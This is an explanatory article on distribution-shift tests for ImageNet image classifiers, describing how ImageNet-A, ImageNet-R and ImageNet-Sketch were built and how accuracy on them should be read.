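# Distribution-shift tests for image classifiers and how to read gains after fine-tuning

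## What is a distribution-shift test for an image classifier?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture, scores each class on a fixed list, such as "lemon", "box turtle" or "acoustic guitar", and predicts the class with the highest score. A distribution-shift test measures how often the predictions are right when the pictures differ systematically from those used in training but the class names stay the same. For a classifier trained on ordinary photographs of lemons, the test might use pencil drawings of lemons or photographs of them from unusual angles. A "distribution" is the whole population of images that a particular way of collecting them would produce, and the shift is the change from one population to another. Researchers use these tests to compare models and to check whether further training has made a model better or worse on images unlike those it was trained on.

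### ImageNet and top-1 accuracy

Most of the tests take their classes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted under the nouns of WordNet, a dictionary-like database of English. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, counted 14,197,122 labelled images in it, under 21,841 headings. "ImageNet" usually means a much smaller selection, made for a yearly competition that began in 2010. Since 2012 that selection has had 1,000 classes, some of them very narrow (120 are breeds of dog). It has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images. The organisers withhold the test labels, so researchers mostly report scores on the validation images. Most of the experiments in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), for example, used the validation set as the test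 set.

Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the classifier gives the correct class the highest score. Each image has exactly one correct label, even if the photograph shows several things. Top-5 accuracy counts an image as correct if the right class is among the five highest scores. The competition ranked its entries by top-5 error, and according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, compared with roughly 5% for a trained human. Work on distribution shift mostly uses top-1 accuracy and gives differences in percentage points, so a rise from 60% to 63% is reported as 3 percentage points.

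### Why an ordinary test score can be too high

The ImageNet team found its pictures by typing class names into several image search engines, in English and in translation, and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to check them. It collected the validation and test images the same way and divided them at random. Testing on such images is a sensible way to check that a classifier has done more than memorise its training pictures, but any habit of the people who took the training photographs is also present in the validation photographs.

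Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, give the example of telling a tortoise from a sea turtle. A person might look at the shell, which is domed in tortoises and flat in sea turtles, or at the feet. But people tend to photograph sea turtles in the sea and tortoises on land, so the background is almost enough to tell them apart. A classifier that relied on blue water would do well on any test set with the same pattern, and its score could match that of a classifier that had learned about shells. But it would misclassify a sea turtle on a beach.

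Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran three photographs of cows through a commercial recognition service. For cows on an alpine pasture, it returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore" but not "cow". For another seaside photograph, the closest label was "mammal".

The main evidence in Beery and colleagues' paper comes from camera traps, fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. They trained a classifier on images from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on images taken at those locations on other days and at nine new locations in the same region. The top-1 error was 19.06% at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new ones. Cropping each image down to the animal lowered the errors to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error still more than doubled at the new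 locations, so the scenery around the animal is probably not the whole explanation. They thought a different mix of species didn't explain the gap, since the overall mix was similar in the two groups. *WildIng* (2026) pairs these images with camera-trap pictures from the Serengeti to test recognition across continents.

Accuracy can fall on a new test set even when it is designed to match the old one. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated ImageNet's collection process as closely as they could. They went back to the photo-sharing site Flickr, kept to images from a similar period and followed the original labelling instructions to collect 10,000 new photographs. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points across a wide range of models, and the model that did best on the old images went from 82.9% to 72.2%. With 10,000 images, random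 error is about 1 point either way, so chance cannot explain the drop. Recht and colleagues concluded that their new images were slightly harder, and they could recover the old scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidates. A later re-analysis, cited by Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, corrected for a statistical bias in how the new images were chosen and estimated the drop at only 3.6 points. A drop therefore depends on how the test set was made as well as on the classifier, and the two effects are hard to separate even in this mild case.

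### Reference and shifted test sets

The reference test set, here the ImageNet validation images, is drawn from the same kind of data that the model is tuned on. A shifted test set has the same class names but images of a different kind or origin. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) uses "reference" and "shifted" instead of the more common "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution" because some of the models in the study were never trained on ImageNet, so ImageNet is not in-distribution for them.

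Several shifted sets cover only some of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so comparing accuracy on them with accuracy on all of ImageNet can be misleading. ImageNet-R, a set of artworks, toys and the like, has 200 classes. ResNet-50, a neural network often used as a standard of comparison, gets about 76% of ImageNet's validation images right when choosing among all 1,000 classes. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues measured its accuracy as 92.1% (7.9% error) on the validation images of ImageNet-R's 200 classes and 36.1% on ImageNet-R itself. The drop is therefore 56 points, whereas subtracting from 76% would give only 40. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes the usual remedy, which is to restrict the model's predictions to the same 200 classes on both sets.

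In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues call a shift natural if the test set contains only unmodified images, and synthetic if somebody altered existing images to test robustness. A pencil sketch from the web counts as natural because nobody made it by processing a test photograph. ImageNet-C, a well-known synthetic test, applies 19 kinds of damage, including noise, blur and simulated weather, to all the validation images at five levels of severity. Another synthetic test repaints the validation photographs in the textures of artworks.

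A synthetic shift is exactly defined, because the experimenter has the original image and knows what changed. In a natural shift, many things change together, such as lighting, viewpoint, the choice of objects and the photographer's taste, and nobody can list them all. Natural shifts are still closer to what a classifier encounters in use, and Taori and colleagues, comparing 204 ImageNet models, found that robustness to synthetic shifts was at most a weak guide to robustness to natural ones. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues dispute the stronger claim that methods that help with synthetic damage cannot help elsewhere, and report some that also raised accuracy on ImageNet-R.

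Five natural shifts come up together most often:

- ImageNetV2 is the set of 10,000 photographs that Recht and colleagues gathered by repeating ImageNet's own collection process.
- ImageNet-R contains 30,000 renditions, meaning depictions other than ordinary photographs, such as paintings, toys and sculptures, of 200 ImageNet classes.
- ImageNet-Sketch, from Wang and colleagues, contains about 50,000 black-and-white sketches, roughly 50 for each of the 1,000 classes.
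- ObjectNet, which Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) collected, shows objects against random backgrounds, at random rotations and from random viewpoints, and shares 113 of its 313 classes with ImageNet.
- ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unaltered photographs from 200 ImageNet classes, all of which ResNet-50 classifiers got wrong.

Distribution-shift test sets are for testing, not training. ObjectNet's licence even forbids tuning a model on it (*ObjectNet Dataset*, 2020).

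### Pre-training, fine-tuning and zero-shot classification

The classifiers in question are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a large number of adjustable values called weights. It helps to think of such a network as two parts. An encoder turns the image $x$ into a vector, a list of numbers that one can write as $g(x)$. A last layer then turns the vector into class scores. If $W$ is a table with one column of weights for each class, the scores are

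$$f(x) = g(x)^{\top} W,$$

so the score for "lemon" comes from multiplying the image vector by the lemon column, entry by entry, and adding up.

Pre-training is the first, long round of training, usually on a very large and general dataset. Fine-tuning trains the resulting model further, typically on labelled images for one task, such as the ImageNet training set. It adjusts the weights so that the correct class of each training image gets a higher probability. Wortsman and colleagues study the two usual forms. End-to-end fine-tuning changes all the weights, including those in the encoder. The other form trains only a linear classifier, $W$, and keeps the encoder fixed, so each image's vector stays the same. Either form can substantially raise accuracy on the reference test set while lowering it on shifted ones.

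Some models can classify images before any fine-tuning. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI pre-trained on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying text. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes the method. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and both produce vectors of the same length. Training takes 32,768 image-text pairs at a time and adjusts the weights so that the vectors of an image and its own text point in similar directions, while those of mismatched images and texts point in different ones.

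That is enough to build a classifier out of nothing but class names:

1. Write a caption for every class, for example "a photo of a lemon".
2. Run each caption through the text encoder to get one vector per class.
3. Run the picture through the image encoder to get its vector.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between the image vector and each caption vector, a number that is 1 when the two point in exactly the same direction.
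5. Predict the class whose caption has the highest similarity.

The caption vectors need computing only once. They form the columns of a table like the $W$ above, one per class, but these weights come from captions rather than from labelled images as in a conventional classifier. The untouched model and a fine-tuned version therefore have the same form, and one can run both on the same test images.

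Radford and colleagues reported that their best CLIP model reached 76.2% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, about the same as the original ResNet-50, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. They call this zero-shot classification. The term has an older, narrower meaning, which is recognizing kinds of object that were absent from training, but they explicitly use it more broadly to mean that the model wasn't trained on this particular dataset. CLIP therefore counts as zero-shot on ImageNet even though its training data almost certainly included many pictures of ImageNet objects such as lemons.

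The wording of the captions affects a zero-shot score. A class name alone can be ambiguous. ImageNet, for example, has one class for the crane that is a machine and another for the crane that is a bird. A bare name is also unlike most of the text in CLIP's training data, which tends to come in whole sentences. Writing "A photo of a …" before the name raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. Radford and colleagues then wrote 80 different captions per class, such as "A photo of a big …" and "A photo of a small …", and averaged their vectors into one. This method, called prompt ensembling, added another 3.5 points. Neither step changes the model's weights, so two zero-shot scores for the same model are comparable only if the captions were the same.

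### Adversarial attacks and unknown classes

*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a fixed set of unaltered photographs that is adversarial only in which photographs were kept. Its name and the paper's title make it easy to confuse with an adversarial attack, which deliberately alters an image, usually by changes too small to notice, until a model misclassifies it. The attack in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024), for example, runs for 40 steps and computes new changes for every model tested. It may change each pixel value by at most 0.5/255, which is half of one brightness level in an ordinary digital image. In the terms of Taori and colleagues, pixel-level attacks are a synthetic shift and ImageNet-A is a natural one.

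The same paper introduced a companion set, ImageNet-O, for a different purpose. Its 2,000 images show things that belong to none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, such as a *Tyrannosaurus rex*, for which the nearest class is the triceratops. Every answer the classifier could give would be wrong, so accuracy is not a useful measure. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues instead measure whether the classifier is less confident on these images than on images of known classes. This task is called "out-of-distribution detection". It is easy to confuse with a distribution-shift test because many papers also describe sketches or odd photographs of known classes as "out-of-distribution". In a distribution-shift test of the kind described above, every image belongs to one of the known classes.

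## How is ImageNet-A built, and why do classifiers fail on it?

Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A by adversarial filtering, which means keeping only the test images that a chosen model gets wrong. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, they explain that classifiers can get ordinary test photographs right by using shortcuts, such as recognising a cow by its pasture. Removing every photograph that a standard model gets right should also remove most of those that such a shortcut can solve. Builders of language tests had already used filtering to remove the easiest examples, but Hendrycks and colleagues also removed those of medium difficulty and kept only the hardest.

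### Selecting the photographs

The team first cut ImageNet's 1,000 classes to 200, chosen so that confusing any two would be an egregious error, such as mistaking a Persian cat for a candle, rather than a forgivable one, such as mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier. They avoided classes that are rare ("snow leopard"), have changed in appearance since 2012 ("iPod"), are vague ("spiral"), are often just the backdrop of a picture ("valley") or overlap with another class ("honeycomb" and "bee house").

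Next they used labels and tags added by users to find and download photographs of each class from sites including iNaturalist (where users post and label pictures of wildlife), Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo. ImageNet's existing test set was too small, because the filter would have removed every image in some classes.

The team filtered the photographs with two ResNet-50 classifiers trained on ImageNet's training images. One was then fine-tuned on the 200 chosen classes, while the other kept its 1,000 classes but could answer only with those 200. Both models classified ten crops (rectangular pieces) of each photograph. If either model classified any crop correctly, the team deleted the photograph. They also deleted it if either model gave the true class more than 15% confidence, which removed near misses.

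Some mistakes, such as the confusion between Persian cats and lynxes, were far too common among the surviving photographs, so the team allowed at most 15 photographs per type of confusion. Graduate students then picked photographs by hand from this shortlist, keeping clear ones with a correct label and only one of the classes in view. They had memorised the classes so they would notice a second one. This left 7,500 photographs, an average of 37.5 per class.

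The dragonfly class shows how severe the selection was. The team downloaded 81,413 dragonfly photographs from iNaturalist. The filter left 8,925 of them, and the cap on repeated confusions left 1,452. From these the students picked 80, about one in a thousand of the photographs downloaded, though with more time they could have picked hundreds more. The two ResNet-50s got almost nine in ten of the downloaded photographs right on at least one crop, or came close, so 2% accuracy on ImageNet-A doesn't mean that a classifier is wrong about 98% of the dragonfly photographs on the web.

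Hendrycks and colleagues checked the result in two ways. The first was the Fréchet Inception Distance, which runs two sets of images through a neural network and compares the statistics of the resulting vectors. Two samples from the same population get a value near zero. The distance between ImageNet's validation and test images was about 0.99, while the distance from ImageNet-A to either set was about 50. That is a large shift, but it could come from the filter, from collecting new photographs from different websites, or from both.

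For the other check, the team estimated that its graduate students get about 90% of ImageNet-A right. Ordinary classifiers reach 90% or more on the usual ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes, so if the estimate is sound, people do about as well on ImageNet-A as classifiers do on the usual photographs.

### What the mistakes look like

After viewing tens of thousands of candidate photographs, the team described several kinds of mistake that classifiers repeatedly made, based on impressions rather than counts.

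Many mistakes seem to come from the background. The models associated wood with nails, snow with shovels, and dumpsters with garbage trucks. They also predicted "hummingbird" from just a hummingbird feeder, and "white-headed capuchin", a monkey, from just leafy branches.

Colour and texture can also mislead a classifier. One model confidently labelled a photograph "banana" but classified it correctly after the colours were changed. Other mistakes seem to come from applying a class too broadly. The models tended to label anything metal "sundial" and any pattern of thin radiating lines "harvestman", a spider-like animal with long thin legs. They also labelled bicycles and even circles "tricycle".

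Some errors have no obvious explanation. For a swimming alligator, the predictions changed erratically from frame to frame and included "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel".

### Early attempts to raise the score

The two ResNet-50s used to filter the images score close to zero on ImageNet-A by construction, while random guessing among its 200 classes gives 0.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch as a baseline and then tried to improve on it. The scores below are several years old, and models trained on web images have since scored much higher.

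| Model or change | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| New ResNet-50 (baseline) | 2.17% |
| Adversarial training (practice on attacked images) | 1.68% |
| Style transfer (training images repainted in the textures of artworks) | 2.30% |
| AugMix (blends of several altered versions of an image) | 3.8% |
| Cutout (random patches blanked out) | 4.4% |
| MoEx (feature statistics swapped between images) | 5.5% |
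| Mixup (pairs of images and their labels blended) | 6.6% |
| CutMix (a patch of one image pasted onto another) | 7.3% |
| Pre-training on Places365, a set of scenes | 1.56% |
| Pre-training on ImageNet-21K | 11.41% |
| ResNet-152 (the same design with more layers) | 6.05% |
| Res2Net-50 (ResNet-50 with redesigned blocks) | 14.59% |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base (a vision transformer) | 28.2% |

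Rows three to eight are forms of data augmentation, which varies the training images artificially. The best of them added about 5 percentage points. Style transfer is known to help a great deal with synthetic damage such as noise and blur, but here it added only 0.13 points. Training on more data helped more than augmentation. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-21K and then fine-tuned on the usual 1,000 classes gained 9.24 points. ImageNet-21K is essentially the full ImageNet collection, with roughly ten times as many images as the usual training set.

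Changes to the network's internal design, or architecture, brought the largest gains, and "Natural Adversarial Examples" concludes that they are the most promising route. However, the table does not isolate the effect of the transformer design, because DeiT was also trained with Mixup, which alone raised a ResNet-50's score by about 4 points. DeiT-small scored roughly 19%, and after accounting for Mixup, the difference between it and Res2Net-50, which has about as many weights, could be small.

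To test whether a model could learn ImageNet-A, the team fine-tuned the baseline ResNet-50 on 80% of the set and tested it on the other 20%. Top-1 accuracy on the held-out photographs stayed below 2% and top-5 accuracy below 5%, so there was no clear improvement. The experiment used a single architecture and only about 30 training photographs per class, and a stronger model might do better. Still, the result suggests that the errors share no simple pattern that a ResNet-50 could learn from 6,000 examples. The cap on repeated confusions probably contributed, since it removed most of the repetition a model could have learned from.

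### Is ImageNet-A a test of resemblance to ResNet-50?

If a test set contains only images that one model misclassifies, that model scores 0% on it, even if it is accurate on the original pool. For example, if model A classifies 9,000 of 10,000 photographs correctly, the filtered set consists of the 1,000 it gets wrong.

Suppose that model B gets the same 9,000 right and 100 of the others as well. Its accuracy on the pool is 91%, only 1 point higher than model A's, but it scores 10% on the filtered set. Model C also gets 9,000 of the pool right, but 500 of those are photographs that model A misses. C is therefore as accurate as A on the pool, yet it scores 50% on the filtered set. If model C had been used as the filter instead, C would have scored 0% and A 50%. A model can therefore score higher than the filter model on a filtered test by being more accurate or just by making different mistakes.

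Taori and colleagues saw the effect of this filter when they plotted each model's accuracy on ImageNet-A against its accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes. The points form what they call a "knee" at ResNet-50. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet score close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above ResNet-50, each additional percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least 8 additional points on ImageNet-A. On test sets made without a filter, accuracy drops less at first, but later models close the gap slowly.

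The arithmetic above explains most of this shape. The photographs a weaker model classifies correctly are mostly ones ResNet-50 also gets right, and the filter has removed those. ImageNet-A contains only ResNet-50's mistakes, so when a stronger model corrects some of them, the improvement looks much bigger than it would on an unfiltered set. The accuracy scale probably adds to the steepness. Good classifiers are already above 90% on these classes, so one more point removes a tenth or more of their remaining errors.

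Taori and colleagues concluded that adversarial filtering doesn't necessarily produce a harder shift, and can produce a test that is hard only for the models of its time. They point to Swag, a filtered test of common-sense reasoning in language. When it appeared, the best model got 59% and a human expert got 85%. Two months later, a new model, BERT, got 86%.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the errors transfer to models that weren't used in the filtering, and their own figures support this. DenseNet-121, which has a different architecture, scores 2.16% on ImageNet-A, almost the same as the new ResNet-50. VGG-19 scores 2.11% and AlexNet 1.77%. If the photographs were hard only for two particular ResNet-50s, these networks should have done much better. DeiT-base, which doesn't use ResNet-50's convolutions (small sliding filters), still misclassifies almost 72% of the photographs.

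These models are not fully independent, though, because they were all trained on the same ImageNet images. They could share shortcuts for that reason alone, whatever their architecture.

A set filtered with a very different model offers a direct test of how the choice of filter model affects results. Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, pooled images from ImageNet, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and several other sets, and kept those that one CLIP model (ViT-L/14) got wrong however they framed the picture. After removing doubtful labels, they had 10,980 images. The CLIP model scores far higher than ViT-B/32, a transformer trained on ImageNet, on ImageNet-A (71.28% against 9.64%), but far lower on ImageNet-Hard (1.86% against 18.52%). A related CLIP model that takes larger images gets only 2.02% on ImageNet-Hard.

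The set is also hard for other models. Taesiri and colleagues tested 68 models from OpenCLIP, an open-source family of CLIP-style models, and all scored below 16%. The best model of any kind reached 39%. So errors transfer between models, as Hendrycks and colleagues argue, but close relatives of the filter model lose additional accuracy.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) saw the same combination in language tasks. They filtered four datasets with each of 18 models and tested all the models on every filtered set. Stronger filters generally lowered every model's score. On one dataset, where most models had scored 80% to 90%, none scored above 45% after the strongest filter was applied. But the order of the models changed with the choice of filter, and a model did much worse if it came from the same pre-trained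 base as the filter. The filters also kept a disproportionate share of the examples whose labels annotators disagreed about. Image classifiers may behave differently, but a model's rank on ImageNet-A probably depends partly on how much it differs from ResNet-50.

### Background, object size and framing

The filter explains why ResNet-50 fails on these photographs, but not what makes them difficult. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) compared the stingrays and red foxes in ImageNet-A with those in ImageNet, then looked at many other classes. The backgrounds in ImageNet-A were more cluttered, the objects often filled much less of the frame, and the surroundings were more often unusual. For example, ImageNet's stingrays are mostly in water, while some of ImageNet-A's are on the shore or in the air.

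They then computed heatmaps for 100 random ImageNet-A photographs to show which regions contributed most to a classifier's prediction. The classifier got 6 of the 100 right. In about 70% of the misclassified photographs, the highlighted region did not overlap the object. The classifier labeled one stingray "volcano" with 88% confidence, apparently because of its surroundings.

Heatmaps only suggest a cause, so Li and colleagues also had ten volunteers crop each photograph to a box around its object. The volunteers discarded 127 photographs that showed objects of several classes or whose object they could not recognise even when given the label, including one labelled "ambulance" that contained no ambulance. On the remaining 7,373, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 0% to 25.17% after cropping.

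That figure is hard to interpret because a model that starts at zero can only improve, and almost any change to the pictures would produce a few correct answers. Gains by models that were not used to filter the images are better evidence. ResNeXt-101, a larger relative of ResNet-50, went from 5.85% to 34.80%. The best model in the comparison, an EfficientNet-B7 with a special form of adversarial training, went from 44.73% to 59.63%.

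Cropping removes the background and also makes the object larger, because the classifier stretches every picture to the same input size. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues sorted the crops by size and gave ResNet-50 smaller inputs for the smaller crops, so that each object stayed about as large as in the full photograph. Accuracy was then 16.94%. They attribute the gain up to that point to the missing background and the remaining 8 points or so to the larger object. The split is approximate because the network had trained on larger inputs, which probably lowered its accuracy on the small ones, so the background could account for more of the gain. Doubling the input size for all crops raised accuracy to 27.03%.

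Accuracy also improves when the model has to find the object itself. Li and colleagues used the same networks inside object detectors, which propose boxes and label what is inside them. Larger input images alone raised ResNeXt-101's accuracy only from 5.85% to 7.43%, but it reached 22.31% as part of a detector. The detectors had learned from boxes drawn on about 110,000 ImageNet photographs, which gave them location information that ordinary classifiers don't get.

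Taesiri and colleagues found that an even cruder change raises accuracy, because the objects in ImageNet-A tend to be in the middle of the picture. They enlarged each photograph and kept only the centre, without looking for the object or changing the model. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 0.09% to 14.58%, more than any of the data augmentations in the table above achieved. They warn that a higher score on ImageNet-A could therefore mean that a model has learned to zoom in on the centre, rather than to recognise objects in unusual forms, which is what the test was meant to measure.

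Framing does not explain all of the failures. Taesiri and colleagues tried 324 versions of every photograph, combining 36 zoom levels with nine positions, and counted a photograph as solved if the classifier labeled any version correctly. This rule is very generous, since nobody would know in advance which version to trust. ResNet-50 still misclassified all 324 versions of a third of the photographs in ImageNet-A.

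By contrast, zooming in on the centre lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-A, perhaps because CLIP uses some of the background or already finds the relevant region without help. But taking the most confident answer over ten standard crops raised the same model's accuracy from 71.28% to 78.25% without any tuning. Cropping alone can therefore account for a 7-point difference between two ImageNet-A scores.

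It is less clear how much CLIP depends on backgrounds. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) used photographs labelled by what makes them unusual. After accounting for overall accuracy, CLIP models did better than other ImageNet models on small objects and odd textures, worse on unusual poses and partly visible objects, and about the same on unusual backgrounds. Another test, CounterAnimals, has photographs of 45 kinds of animal in common and uncommon surroundings. According to *SwordBench* (2026), CLIP models do decently on animals in common surroundings and significantly worse on those in uncommon ones, which the test's creators took as a sign that CLIP relies partly on the background.

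*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) objects that CounterAnimals divides its photographs by CLIP's accuracy, so a drop between the groups need not come from the background. The same objection applies to browsing ImageNet-A, noticing strange backgrounds, and concluding that they cause the errors. The filter kept photographs that were misclassified, and these could differ from ordinary ones in many other ways. The cropping experiments avoid most of this problem because they compare the same object with and without its surroundings.

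Li and colleagues made ImageNet-A-Plus to test how difficult the images remain when the background matters less. They dropped photographs with extremely small objects, cropped the rest so that the object filled about as much of the frame as is usual for its class in ImageNet, and again removed any that ResNet-50 classified correctly after cropping. That left 3,286 photographs. The best EfficientNet-B7 got 49.57% of them right, compared with 35.48% on the uncropped originals.

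Li and colleagues also tested people on 600 of these photographs. Four volunteers practised on ImageNet images, and the two who then reached 90% on ordinary validation photographs took the test, scoring 79.5% and 76.7%. Both scores are below the 90% Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for ImageNet-A as a whole, though the photographs differ and two people are a small sample. They are still far above the score of the best classifier in the comparison. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the objects, which may be partly hidden, poorly lit or seen from an odd angle. The classifiers also tended to do best on the photographs that both people recognised and worst on the 47 that neither did.

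## How are ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R built, and what do they test?

ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R test classifiers on renditions of ImageNet's classes, whereas the unusual pictures in ImageNet-A are all photographs. People cope well with the change from photographs to renditions. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an experiment in which people recognised scenes from line drawings as quickly and accurately as from photographs, and others in which some non-human primates recognised shapes in line drawings.

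ImageNet contains few renditions because its makers tried to exclude them, with instructions that specified "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." Recht and colleagues kept this exclusion when they repeated the collection process for ImageNetV2. Some renditions got into ImageNet anyway, especially for classes like "triceratops", since no photos of the living animal exist. Training sets collected from the web, by contrast, probably include many drawings.

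### Collecting the sketches

Wang and colleagues built ImageNet-Sketch to match the ImageNet validation set in classes and number of images. Earlier sketch datasets covered fewer classes, with 7 in one, 125 in another and 345 in Google's *Quick, Draw!*. For each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by the class name, restricted the results to black and white, and took 100 images. They then deleted by hand any that were irrelevant or showed a similar but different class. If fewer than 50 remained, they added flipped and rotated copies.

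Wang and colleagues give the total as 50,000 images, exactly 50 per class, both in their paper and on their dataset page, *ImageNet Sketch*. The released set is slightly larger. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists 50,889 images, so some classes must have more than 50. Wang and colleagues also report that AlexNet, an early and fairly small network, classified 6,123 sketches correctly, or 12.04%, which implies a total of about 50,850. This small discrepancy can affect a comparison, because dividing the number of correct answers by 50,000 instead of 50,889 would turn a score of 60% into 61%.

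### What a sketch leaves out

A black-and-white sketch keeps an object's outline and the arrangement of its parts, but it has no colour, usually little realistic texture, and often no background. Wang and colleagues wanted such images because they were trying to train classifiers to use an object's overall structure. They argued that this structure makes something a guitar or a tortoise, whereas a small patch of colour or texture may predict the class only in the particular images collected.

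Some of AlexNet's mistakes fit this idea. It labelled a stethoscope "hook", a tricycle "safety pin" and an Afghan hound "swab" (a mop). Wang and colleagues suggest that it was responding to the curve of the stethoscope, part of the tricycle's frame and the dog's fur. But they chose these examples from mistakes that their own training method had corrected, so the examples are weak evidence for the idea. Relying on overall structure can also cause mistakes. Their network, trained to depend less on small patches, labelled two keyboards with missing keys "crossword puzzle", while the original AlexNet labelled them correctly.

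Sketches keep some information besides shape. A sketched giant panda still has its black-and-white markings, and an artist can draw fur or shade a surface. Another of the 1,000 classes is bookshop, and because a bookshop is a place, a sketch of one consists largely of what would be background in other pictures.

### Do ImageNet classifiers rely on texture?

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) argued that convolutional neural networks (CNNs) recognise objects mainly by their texture, such as fur or skin, while people rely mainly on shape. CNNs, such as AlexNet and ResNet-50, scan an image with small filters. The paper made the idea that classifiers neglect shape widely known.

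Geirhos and colleagues first tested people and networks on black silhouettes and on pictures reduced to their edges. The networks did much worse than people, but the researchers pointed out that the networks had never seen such pictures, so they could have failed because the pictures were unfamiliar in general rather than because the texture was missing. A low score on ImageNet-Sketch could also have either cause.

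Geirhos and colleagues therefore made pictures in which the shape and the texture belong to different classes. They used a program that repaints one picture in the style of another, producing, for example, a cat with elephant skin. ResNet-50 labelled this picture "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence, and none of its top three answers was a cat. The full experiment had 1,280 such pictures and 16 broad categories. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share matching the shape was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet and 22.1% for ResNet-50.

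The preference depends on the training images. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, it chose the shape 81% of the time. They also tested a network that can use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels and cannot learn how the patches fit together. After training on ordinary ImageNet photographs, it had the right class among its top five answers for 70.0% of the validation images, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50. A network can therefore do fairly well on ImageNet without learning the overall shapes of objects. When the patch-based network was trained and tested on the repainted images instead, its top five answers included the right class only 10.0% of the time.

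Later work has questioned the experiment with conflicting shapes and textures because the texture covers the background as well as the object, so it fills much more of the image than the shape does. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports that ResNet-50 classified images by texture less often as the background was faded to white.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) adds two objections. The repainting also transfers colours and pieces of contour, so the "texture" is partly shape. And the people in the experiment answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's outline, which may have encouraged them to judge by shape.

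Burgert and colleagues replaced the forced choice with a test that weakens one cue at a time. They took 50 ordinary photographs for each of the same 16 categories and altered them in four ways. They smoothed away texture with a filter that mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to grey. They broke up the overall shape by cutting each photograph into 9 squares and shuffling them, and used 36 squares to break up the shapes of the parts as well. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and models kept on the altered photographs.

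| | Texture smoothed | Colour removed | 9 squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9% | 99.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5% | 92.4% | 83.2% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7% | 94.8% | 94.3% | 61.8% |
| CLIP | 94.9% | 98.4% | 95.9% | 75.8% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mostly on local shape (the shapes of parts) and are not inherently biased towards texture. They also conclude that better training greatly reduces this dependence, since the two ResNet-50s have the same architecture.

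The alterations were not equally strong, which makes the comparison between texture and shape less clear. When Burgert and colleagues measured the effects on 800 ImageNet images, smoothing left about 52% of the texture by their measure, while shuffling 36 squares left only about 18% of the shape. This could explain some of the difference between 79.5% and 27.6%. Shuffling also creates new edges between the squares, which may confuse a network independently of the missing shape.

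Comparing people and models on the same alteration is safer. Smoothing lowered the accuracy of the ResNet-50 with basic training by about a fifth, and that of people by only about 2%. So that network probably depends on texture more than people do, even if the original experiment exaggerated the difference and local shape matters more.

A low score on ImageNet-Sketch is hard to attribute to texture alone. A drawing leaves out most of the texture, but it also turns each part into lines, so an eye or a wheel doesn't have quite the same local shape as in a photograph. A classifier that relied on either texture or local shape would have trouble. The missing colour probably matters less, because even the weaker ResNet-50 did well on grey photographs.

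### Collecting the renditions in ImageNet-R

ImageNet-R has fewer classes than ImageNet-Sketch but many more styles. Hendrycks and colleagues collected most of its 30,000 images from Flickr by searching for a class and a style together, such as "lighthouse cartoon". Other styles included embroidery, origami, graffiti, tattoos, plush objects and video games. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk selected the images that showed the class, and graduate students then checked the labels and removed images that showed more than one class.

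For ImageNet-R, the team chose 200 classes that are clearly different from one another, as in ImageNet-A, and that people often depict. Renditions of strawberries, for example, are easier to find than renditions of radiators. Because this selection favours popular subjects, a score on ImageNet-R may not hold for the other 800 ImageNet classes.

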